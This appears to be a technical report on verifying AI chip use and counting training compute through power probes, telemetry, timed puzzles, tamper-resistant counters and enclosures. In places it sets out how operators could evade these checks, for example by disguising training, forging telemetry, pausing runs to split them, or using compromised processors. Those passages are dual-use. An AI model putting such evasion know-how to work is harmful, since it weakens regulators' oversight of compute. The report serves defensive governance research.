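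Comparing these rates with the 43% worst case for telemetry unfairly favours them, because Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, while the telemetry tests used 20 families. Gargiulo and Kulp also describe their tests as a first look at adversarial behaviour, not a full test.

The disguises cut training throughput by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to process the same data. The most effective disguise also restricts training to a small share of the model's weights, which makes it better suited to adjusting an existing model than to training a new one. Forging telemetry, by contrast, barely slows the work. This difference is the best argument for measuring from outside, because an operator who can't touch the probe has to change the work itself to disguise it.

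### Do the classifiers work on new recordings?

Gargiulo and Kulp published two classifiers, one trained on the disguises and one without them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested both on 23.4 hours of new recordings from an H200 of the same type. In three of the runs, training shared the chip with inference. The classifier trained on disguises caught all three but also labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-processing windows but missed the training in one of the three runs completely. Some loss of accuracy was likely, because the new recordings used slower sampling and a much smaller model (168 million parameters). But a verifier would face similar differences and would not know in advance which error to expect.

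Kimpson's own method checks whether the chip's work matches what the operator declared, rather than whether the chip is training. The verifier first records the current while the operator's own chip runs the declared work. Software learns the normal range from this recording and flags anything outside it, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

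It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for just half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. There were no false alarms during inference, though half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of up to six an hour.

The check's reliability depends on its reference. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, a mistake any verifier would notice. It is more dangerous if an operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording the reference, because the software then learns to accept training and raises no alarm during either declared work or hidden training. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. The verifier would also need to record more than one session, because a reference from a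 single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since non-AI computing triggers it just as training does. The check suits an operator with a few steady workloads. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to declare and record so many kinds of work that the check might not be practical. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows as the number of workloads rises.

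Measurements taken from outside a chip are worse at showing how much work it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied by a factor of two, mainly because of which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator who does the declared work with less energy than expected can use the rest for hidden work, and the total will still be consistent with the declaration.

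In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This is an upper bound, but one schedule the researchers constructed did hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% under the strictest extra conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work. A power meter can therefore support a count of operations but can't replace it.

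### Timing the answers to puzzles

In Monfared and colleagues' method, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is also doing something else. The researchers built four kinds of puzzle, each of which strains a different part of the chip: repeated hashing (calculating a short fingerprint from a larger piece of data), a long chain of squarings, the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and a memory test. They tested the puzzles on an H100 and on a T4, an older and much smaller data-centre chip.

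The memory test gave the clearest result. It works as follows:

1. The verifier fills most of the chip's fast memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. The test on the H100 used 60 gigabytes.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends a set of fresh random numbers, so that the operator can't prepare an answer in advance.
3. The chip uses these numbers to calculate a hash of the stored data. The hash function jumps around in memory, and each jump depends on what the chip has just read, so the chip can't fetch the data ahead of time.
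4. The verifier checks that the hash is correct and compares the time taken with the normal time.

If the operator has moved the random data into the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests on the H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to tell easily that the data had been moved. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the random data out of the chip's memory and visibly delayed the answer. A model small enough to fit beside the data would not push any out.

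The time needed to solve the hashing and multiplication puzzles depends on luck, because the chip keeps trying until a result falls below a target. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so even an idle chip takes at least three times the average on about 5% of puzzles, and one slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is doing other work. If the verifier averages the times for 20 puzzles, an idle chip's result will exceed about 1.4 times the expected average only 5% of the time, which makes smaller slowdowns detectable. On the T4, the hashing puzzle slowed moderately when run alongside a model with 1.1 billion parameters and more alongside one with 7 billion. The multiplication puzzle showed the same pattern on the H100.

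A slow answer shows that the chip has less spare capacity than it should. If the multiplication puzzle is slow but the squaring puzzle takes its normal time, the other work is probably AI, because neural networks rely mostly on the circuits that multiply tables of numbers. But training and inference both use those circuits, so the puzzle times don't show which one is running. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside language models but reported no comparison between training and inference.

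The method would be most useful for checking that chips an operator has declared idle really are idle, because the verifier would expect slow answers from a busy inference cluster anyway.

Monfared and colleagues also measured how each puzzle affected a chip running a language model over ten minutes. The three computing puzzles ran continuously, raising the chip's power draw, taking up memory and noticeably slowing the model. The memory test ran only occasionally, so it had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its data stayed in memory the whole time. That would leave an honest operator only about a quarter of an H100's usual 80 gigabytes for customers' models.

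Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proof. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the puzzles would raise a false alarm or miss a busy chip. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, the puzzles also run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. An operator with a spare H100 could use it to solve puzzles meant for a busy one. Differences in how chips round numbers can show that the right model of chip produced an answer, but not which individual chip did. Monfared and colleagues accept this limit, so the puzzles work only if the verifier already knows how many chips the operator has.

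### Inside and outside measurement compared

| | Telemetry | Current probe | Timed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result so far | 98% of windows right, on nine Nvidia models | 97% of recordings right, on one chip | Slower answers from busy chips, with no error rates |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip's firmware and the software that passes on the readings | The probe and its connection to the verifier | That the chip under test is the one answering |
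| Access | A network connection | Physical access, probably with continuous monitoring on site | A network connection and permission to run programs on the chip |
| Cost | Almost none | Equipment for each chip, and staff to guard it | Computing time and power, or most of the chip's memory |
| Privacy | Low risk: nine coarse readings a second | Higher risk: fast samples may reveal a model's design | Some risk: solving times may hint at what else is running |

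The probe removes the need to trust the operator's software, but the operator then has to trust the verifier's equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical traces to recover a neural network's structure and weights, so a developer would have good reason to object to a device that samples its power cables 10 million times a second. Sampling 38,000 times a second is nearly as good for classification, so the two sides could agree on a slower device that keeps only the 30 statistics. Somebody would still have to check how much those statistics reveal.

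Telemetry and probes might work better together than alone. A verifier could collect telemetry from every chip and put probes on a small random sample to check whether the two agree. An operator who forged the telemetry would then have to make it match the real current on any chip the verifier might choose. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining the two sources, but no experiment has yet tested whether this would expose a forgery.

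### From one chip to a whole rack

Both sets of probe recordings came from the H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a module that mounts directly on a server board and has no separate cable to clamp a probe around. The amount of data is also a problem. At two bytes a sample, 10,000 chips sampled 10 million times a second would produce 200 gigabytes every second, compared with less than one gigabyte at 38,000 samples a second.

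In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham propose a single power meter for a rack or a whole building, because they think a verifier will rarely get access to individual chips. During a large training run, the chips' power draw rises and falls together about once a second, and the researchers' software follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations with a 1% false alarm rate, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings taken twice a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an honest site would still set off about three false alarms a day.

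The strongest of eight disguises escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software detected at least 87% of those runs, even with a stricter false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

All the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre. The simulations leave out energy storage large enough to flatten the site's power draw and erase the rhythm. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues say that any claim about what reaches an outside meter is only a prediction until someone takes measurements at the chip and the meter at the same time.

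These experiments all used Nvidia chips. Training involves a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update on any chip, so chips from Google, AMD or Huawei should produce some recognisable pattern too. How clear the pattern is will depend on their memory and power circuits, and a classifier trained on Nvidia chips may not recognise it. Adapting the puzzles would take more work, because Monfared and colleagues wrote them with Nvidia's software and tuned them to Nvidia's circuits. Each new chip model would need its own record of normal solving times.

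### A measuring rack before a new chip

Building a test setup would now settle more about outside measurement than further analysis would, and it doesn't require a new chip. Researchers could fit one rack with a probe for each chip and a meter on the rack's main supply, then record from all of these at once while the rack trains and serves models of realistic size. This would show how much of the signal still reaches the meter after passing through the power supplies, which simulation can't establish. The rack could be housed in a shared measurement facility, and other researchers could reuse its recordings, as they already can with the recordings from Gargiulo and Kulp and from Kimpson. A red team could then take control of the rack's software, but not the probes, and try to hide a training run.

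Timed puzzles aren't ready to build. Researchers first need to measure the puzzles' error rates while the chip is also running training or inference, which they can do on a few rented chips. They should also test whether a second chip can answer on behalf of a busy one within the time limit. If it can, the puzzles will be of little use against an operator with undeclared chips, however accurate the timing is.

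## How could training compute be counted reliably?

AI chips already count many of their own operations, but nobody has published a chip design with a counter that the chip's owner cannot tamper with. Even a perfect counter on every chip would not be enough, because measuring the compute used to train one model involves three tasks. Each chip has to count its own operations, somebody has to add up the counts from thousands of chips without omissions or double counting, and somebody has to work out how much of the total went into that model. Errors in the second and third tasks can be much larger than errors in a single chip's count.

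### A 29-day training run

An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If 100,000 H100s average 40% of their peak speed, the cluster performs about 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

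Suppose a rule requires the developer to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If every meter reads 5% low, the recorded total passes the threshold a day and a half late, when the true total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the meters are accurate but 10% of the chips lack one, the recorded total passes the threshold about three days late, when the true total is 1.11 × 10^26. Neither delay would matter much, because the threshold is a round number.

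But the 10,000 H100s without meters don't have to work on the declared model. In the same 29 days, they could train a second model to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, without adding to the recorded total. A gap in coverage can therefore hide a whole run, whereas an undercount removes only a small share of each. Attribution errors can be even larger. A developer who falsely reports the original run as four unrelated models of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each stays well under the limit, even with a perfect meter on every chip.

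### What counts as an operation?

Two honest developers could report different totals for the same run if they count operations differently. The basic step in a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, counts this step as two FLOP, which matches how chipmakers usually state their chips' speed. Some sources count it as one, so mixing up the conventions makes the total wrong by a factor of two.

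Number formats are harder to handle. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation is less precise. A rule could give 8-bit operations less weight, but the meter would then have to record the format of every operation. It would also have to cover integer arithmetic, which O'Gara and colleagues list as a separate thing to meter, because developers could otherwise avoid the count by moving work into integer formats. The rule must also specify how to treat sparsity. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications when enough of a model's weights are zero, and those skipped operations could be either counted or excluded.

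To save memory, developers also often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, distinguishes between the operations the model needs and all the operations the chip executes. A model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens needs about 6*ND* operations, of which the forward pass takes 2*ND*. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chip executes 8*ND*, a third more. A meter on the chip would then count 10^26 FLOP for a run that a calculation from the model's dimensions puts at 7.5 × 10^25.

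The rule must also specify which activities belong to a run. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers this. According to a news report, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights, including pre-training (the first, general stage of training), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Under that wording, a failed run whose weights the developer discarded would seem not to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a project uses, which would include failed runs. This total is easier to meter, because a chip performs the same operations whether or not the run later fails.

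In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A meter on the modifier's chips measures only the compute used for the modification, so the original developer has to supply the figure for the original model.

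These choices used to matter less. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Rules often leave out the large amounts of compute that developers now also use to generate synthetic data, to teach models to reason, and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

### Securing the counters chips already have

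The cheapest of the three main metering designs starts with the performance counters in today's chips, which users can reset. On the H100, according to Ansari, these track instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips as well as floating-point operations. A secure meter would work differently:

1. A counter next to the arithmetic circuits goes up as they work.
2. The user has no way to reset it. Only an authorised event, such as the renewal of a licence, can do so.
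3. A protected part of the chip reads the counter at intervals and signs the reading with the chip's private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and subtracts the previous reading to find out how much work the chip has done since.

The weak point is the path between the arithmetic circuits and the signature. Chipmakers left that path open to firmware for debugging. Ansari considers this design the weakest of the three against a hostile operator, and suggests using it in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. The counting circuits already exist, but nobody has published a working version with the protections added.

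Some of the other parts may exist too. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, cites public documents suggesting that the H100 can check its firmware's signature, block a return to older firmware, and keep data in secure memory when the power is off. He estimates that chips with these features could support licences within a year. O'Gara and colleagues report that he favours counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and hard to tamper with.

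Clock cycles show how long a chip has been running but not how many operations it has performed. If a regulator assumes that chips run at 40% of peak, a developer who reaches 50% performs a quarter more operations than the regulator estimates. The regulator could avoid undercounting by assuming that every chip always runs at its peak, but the cluster in the example would then appear to pass 10^26 FLOP after less than 12 days, when it had performed only 4 × 10^25. Cycles therefore suit a rule written in chip-hours better than one written in FLOP.

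### Estimating the count from power

A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from a chip's other readings. A research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried this on a small Nvidia board (*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*) and then on two V100s, which are older data-centre chips (*FLOP Around and Find Out*). The second experiment used 88 simulated training jobs of different shapes. The fellow fitted a formula to two-thirds of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different splits.

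The first formula used power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips, and its median error was 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, which helps a verifier who can install only power meters. A small neural network that used all the readings reduced it to 10.4%.

The fellow then tried to fool the estimators with five strategies. Limiting the chips' power made no difference, but unusually large batches of data and unusual model shapes made the estimates less accurate. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on jobs that used none of these strategies, but it was also the easiest to fool.

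The most damaging trick was to pause the training run briefly. The monitoring software treated a few idle seconds as the end of a job, so three six-second pauses made it record one run as four. The pauses did not change the compute estimate for each moment, so improving the formula would not fix this attribution error.

The tests were fairly easy for the estimator. All the jobs used the same 16-bit format, although format caused most of the variation in energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100. The fellow also acted as both attacker and defender, and did not allow any interference with the readings. Still, the results suggest that power could serve as a rough check on a secure meter.

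### A guarantee processor that keeps a log

Counting accurately on each chip doesn't solve the problem of adding the counts up, because chips keep passing results back and forth. The flexHEG design does most for this second task. Its guarantee processor sits on the chip's connection to the outside world, so it can attach a record to everything the chip sends. Petrie and Aarne set out how this would work:

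1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and starts its count at zero.
2. As the chip works, the processor updates the count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor puts its whole log in front. The log lists every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to its own log. For a chip already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
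5. When data leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it.

Step 4 prevents the double counting described earlier, in which a chip counted its own 2,000 operations twice.

| Event | First chip's log | Second chip's log |
|---|---|---|
| First chip does 2,000 operations | First: 2,000 | Empty |
| It sends its result to the second chip, which does 1,000 | First: 2,000 | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 |
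| The second chip sends its result back | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 (total 3,000) | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 |

The log needs only 28 bytes per chip, 16 for the session number and 12 for the count. A log of a million chips therefore takes up about 30 megabytes, and one for the 100,000 chips in the example takes up about 3. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes minor next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, though it would be a bigger burden on short messages. They suggest that some processors could summarise groups of chips to save space. By contrast, they estimate that a full record of every instruction run on 100,000 chips would grow by one gigabyte per second, reaching 2.5 million gigabytes over 29 days.

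The log also helps show which compute contributed to training. A classifier can't distinguish a chip that generates answers for reinforcement learning from one that serves customers. With the log, the chip's count is sent along with its answers and is added to the training total as soon as a training chip receives them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that generated answers may go uncounted if they are never sent on.

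The log can also attribute too much compute to a training run. It records everything that could have contributed to a result, so if a chip has served customers since its last restart, the log counts that work toward the next training run. The problem is worse with distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs. If the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the log would count all of it toward the small model, which would be over the threshold from the start. A regulator would have to decide whether the larger model's training should count and, if not, write the rule to exclude it.

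#### Work hidden in outside data

A developer could evade a compute cap by removing a half-trained model from the cluster and bringing it back as "training data", which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and confirm its origin, and the processor would check that the data matches what the auditor saw. Alternatively, the processor could accept only data registered some time earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait after registration, reaching 10^27 FLOP by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. The processor could still accept small amounts of unexplained data immediately, such as customers' questions, as long as it kept a running total.

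The same rule gives some protection against chips without meters. If one joined a training run, its results would arrive as outside data, and it would have to send a lot of data to be useful. The protection fails if somebody takes control of a guarantee processor and makes it pass on data without its history. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. Two clusters that each reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP could then train one model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

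The other main weakness is at step 2, where Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor knows how many operations its own chip has done. They suggest getting the figure from performance counters, from the instructions sent to the chip, or from its power use. Performance counters and power use have the problems already described, and counting instructions works only if the chip carries them out. The guarantee processor could check this by repeating a sample of the calculations, but to check even one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power.

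Nobody knows yet how much overhead the design would add. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would accept an overhead of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor. The existing flexHEG prototype measures power and does not keep a log of this kind.

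### Security blocks spread across the chip

Both of the previous designs depend on a few components that an attacker could target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each does a simple job that the chip needs to work, such as directing packets of data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out.

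1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip sends these numbers to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. The allowance falls by one each time the block does its job.
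6. At zero, the block stops, and calculations that depend on it go wrong.

The random number has 128 bits, so it will almost certainly never repeat, and an old licence cannot be reused. The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. The whole block has just under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

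If this design were used as a meter, nobody would need to read it, because the issuer knows how much allowance it has granted and the chip can't have done more than that. But each block's allowance is measured in units of that block's own job. A block that directs data counts packets, and the number of calculations per packet depends on the program. The blocks in the busiest parts of the chip would also run out first. Before the allowances could be converted to FLOP, somebody would have to measure how they fall during many kinds of work, and Petrie doesn't report any such measurements.

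An operator could also look for programs that avoid the blocks. Petrie proposes to counter this by auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks control every route. Ansari points out that the blocks are also exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them. But an attacker would have to disable thousands of them without damaging the chip.

The blocks limit one chip at a time and can't identify which model the work belonged to. Petrie leaves linking work to models for future research, in which the blocks might sign a shared record of the calculations they allowed, or accept licences for particular models only. He bases his size estimates on published circuits and doesn't report building a block. The blocks take up little space, but he expects them to complicate the chip's physical design, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

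| | Secured counters | Guarantee processor | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations or clock cycles on one chip | All the work that could have contributed to a result | How often each block does its own job |
| Task it does best | Counting on one chip | Adding across chips | Limiting one chip |
| Main weak point | Access through firmware | Relies on another source for each chip's count, and one compromised processor can hide work | No known conversion to FLOP |
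| Cost | Lowest, since the counting circuits exist | Extra hardware, and an unknown loss of speed | About 0.5% of the chip, and a harder layout |
| Built so far | Counters, without the protection | A prototype that measures power | Nothing reported |

The three could work together. Secured counters could supply the figure that the guarantee processor needs, and security blocks could enforce a limit if somebody bypassed both. Ansari recommends secured counters for cooperative providers now and guarantee processors for higher assurance later.

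### Counters that cannot run backwards

An operator who can't change a counter directly may still be able to erase its count by cutting the power, because fast counters use memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A secure meter therefore needs a *monotonic counter*, which can only go up and keeps its value without power.

Flash memory keeps its data when the power is off, but it is slow and wears out with use, so a chip can't update a saved count after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does 1.4 × 10^18 operations in that time. If the operator cut the power just before every save, the chip could work almost continuously without its saved count ever increasing.

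O'Gara and colleagues describe two remedies. A capacitor, which stores a little electricity, could give the chip enough time to save the count when the power fails. The chip could also add a fixed amount to the count whenever it starts up. To be safe, that amount would have to cover a full hour at peak speed, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Each chip in the example does 10^21 operations over the run, so each restart would inflate its count by up to 0.36%. An honest operator could tolerate a few restarts, but a chip that restarted every day would overcount by about 10%.

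Tiny fuses offer stronger protection because a burned fuse is hard to restore. The chip burns one fuse for each step of the count, so this method works only for rare events. Petrie calculates that 2,000 fuses could record one licence a day for five years.

The counter also has to be big enough. A 64-bit counter returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10^19, a total that an H100 in the example would reach in about 13 hours. The 12 bytes that Petrie and Aarne set aside for each chip could count to nearly 8 × 10^28.

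Security blocks avoid most of these problems because their allowance starts at zero. If the power is cut, the operator loses any remaining allowance and gains no extra. However, the chip then needs new licences before it can work again, so the issuer has to respond quickly whenever a machine restarts.

When a chip breaks, its counter is lost, but the work it did is still part of the model. With secured counters, the verifier has to keep the chip's last signed reading and assume the chip did as much work as it could have after that. The guarantee processor handles this better, because the other chips already have the broken chip's count in their logs. The replacement chip starts from zero and receives the full log with its first data. The operator also has to store the log with every saved copy of the model. Otherwise, a run that restarts from a saved copy would lose its history or have to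 treat its own weights as outside data.

### How accurate does the count need to be?

Accuracy on a single chip hardly matters if the errors are random. If each chip's count were off by 10% in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the total for 100,000 chips would typically be off by about 0.03%. But an error that goes in the same direction on every chip, such as one caused by an overlooked number format, would not cancel out, and an operator could exploit it.

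Existing rules require little precision. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that developers in the EU may estimate training compute from their hardware use or from the model's design, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An estimate 30% too low would put a model of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP just under the 10^25 threshold. That error is tolerable for a rule that only triggers closer attention, especially as training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Counting or excluding recomputed work can change the total by a third, so a tighter margin would be of little use without stricter definitions of what to count.

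A verifier who doesn't trust the operator can compensate for a known error by investigating at a lower count. If the operator could push the count down by 41%, as in the worst V100 test, the verifier would have to investigate every run that appeared to exceed 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP to catch those above 10^26. Honest developers whose runs fell between the two figures would therefore face extra inspections. The Chicago fellow suggests describing accuracy as the rate of missed runs and false alarms at a given threshold. An average can hide large errors on individual jobs. On the small board, the mean error was only 4.5%, but in 59% of the test splits at least one of the seven jobs was off by more than 10%.

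A compute count must be more accurate when it enforces a cap than when it is only reported. A developer can explain why a reported count is too high, but under a cap, the same error would stop the chips in the middle of a compliant training run. The designer could raise the cap to avoid this, but a dishonest operator could then use the extra compute too.

None of these margins is nearly large enough to cover a training run split into four or a building full of unregistered chips. For a verifier with limited money, a meter that is 10% off on every chip is a better buy than one that is 1% off on most chips. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* treats undeclared training runs as a separate problem from verifying declared ones.

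### From simulation to silicon

Settling the definitions takes only study and agreement, but it should happen before any new chip is built, because a counter that doesn't record number formats can't start doing so after the chip leaves the factory. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that thresholds can't work without clear standards for measuring and reporting.

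Researchers can already rent the chips needed for two other tests. They could run training jobs of known size on recent chips and compare the counters with the true figure across number formats, sparse models and recomputed work. This would show whether the counters are accurate before anyone spends money on protecting them. They could also repeat the power experiment on newer chips, with one team trying to hide operations and another trying to count them.

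The log is mostly software, so much of it can be tested in simulation. A simulated cluster of 100,000 chips, with message sizes and breakdowns copied from real runs, would show how much the log slows training and whether it stays correct when chips fail. Computer scientists could also try to prove that no sequence of messages can make a total too low. Researchers would still have to test on hardware whether a guarantee processor can keep up with a real chip's traffic.

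Researchers could test one-way counters and security blocks on a rewirable chip (an FPGA). They could cut the power to a counter at thousands of different moments and check that it never goes backwards. They could also add security blocks to an open-source design for a small AI chip and measure how well the allowances track FLOP. That measurement would fill the largest gap in Petrie's proposal.

Two questions can only be answered with physical chips and a chip designer's help. The first is whether a secured counter can take its input from a leading chip's arithmetic circuits without the firmware offering a way to bypass it. The second is whether thousands of security blocks can fit into such a chip without slowing it down. A small test chip could partly answer the second question by showing how the blocks behave once manufactured, but only the designer of a full-size chip can determine whether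 there is room for them on the routes where they are needed.

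## How much tampering must the hardware withstand, and how would anyone know?

A chip that only reports on its own use needs only moderate protection if breaking it gives the attacker no power over other chips and leaves marks an inspector will find. A chip that has to stop its owner from doing something needs much stronger protection. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even today's best enclosures. They add that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate, and much of the disagreement about how strong to make the hardware is about that cost.

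### When the owner is the attacker

Locks, cameras and staff checks keep strangers away from the chips in a data centre, but they don't help when the owner is the attacker. An owner can practise on spare chips, ruin as many as it can afford, and work on the attack for years without interruption.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that the tools for imaging and altering chips are getting cheaper, although smaller circuits and more layers of wiring make it harder to find the right spot. They assume an AI chip stays in service for about three years. If each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to keep starting again. These fixes help less against a state that keeps its old chips running.

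O'Gara and colleagues call a device "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not for all. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with it. A tamper-responding device reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys. The first two terms depend on the attacker's budget, so the same device can be tamper-proof against a company but only tamper-resistant against a state. Petrie and colleagues call the flexHEG enclosure "tamper-proof". By this definition it would have to withstand states, and Petrie and Aarne do not claim that existing enclosures can.

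### Layers of protection, from the firmware outwards

Secure boot, which prevents a chip from running firmware without a valid signature, is the cheapest layer of protection because leading AI chips already have it. It stops an owner from simply installing metering firmware that undercounts. It does not help if the signed firmware contains a flaw, and an attacker with the chip in a laboratory can sometimes disrupt the signature check so that it accepts an invalid signature. Designers can make this harder by having the chip run the check several times and compare the results.

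The next layer is on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. Sensors there can detect abnormal voltage, laser light, radiation or sudden temperature changes. Designers can also place the circuits they want to protect next to fragile parts, so that an attacker who digs for them is likely to break something. All this takes up space. Ansari doubts that the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for such sensors and for the extra circuits that hide a key from someone measuring the chip's power use. He bases this on experience with smart cards and payment terminals.

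A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) protects the key itself. It measures small manufacturing differences between parts and turns them into a secret key. The chip recreates the key each time it starts, so an attacker who scans a switched-off chip finds no stored key. The usual kind measures memory cells and protects only the key. A PUF can also measure a mesh of fine wires in the wall of an enclosure. If somebody cuts the wall, the measurements change and the chip can no longer produce the right key.

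An enclosure PUF needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne describe two limits. First, producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that once the key exists, the same circuits could switch to monitoring the enclosure continuously. Second, losing the key disables a chip only if the key unlocks something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. That firmware would be the same on every chip, so an attacker who obtained one unlocked copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all of them.

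A tamper-responding enclosure watches its own wall all the time. It can measure the electrical properties of a wire mesh, or send radio waves around the inside and check whether the echoes have changed. What it should do when it detects a breach depends on its purpose. Erasing the keys is enough to protect secrets and to stop the chip from signing false reports. If the owner must not be able to use the chip afterwards, the enclosure has to destroy it. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do that:

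- **A surge of high voltage from a capacitor.** This needs only simple extra circuits, so a third party could add it to existing chips.
- **Thousands of one-time switches spread through the chip.** These would be very effective, but the manufacturer has to design them in from the start.
- **A thin reactive layer that burns the circuits.** This is the most experimental of the three.

Seals, cameras and inspections make up the outermost layer. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and round-the-clock video, and most data centres have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that people reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but they expect that an operator would struggle to do this across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing.

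Inspectors also have to look for back doors in the design. They can pick chips at random and compare scans of their circuits with the published design, though O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are harder to find in larger and more complex chips. Ansari cites a proposed scale for AI audits whose highest level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware. The scale's proposers consider that level not yet feasible.

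### An enclosure around a 1,200-watt chip

The flexHEG enclosure would have to surround a chip that runs very hot, exchanges huge amounts of data and often needs repair. Engineers developed such enclosures for small security devices, which have none of these characteristics.

#### Cooling

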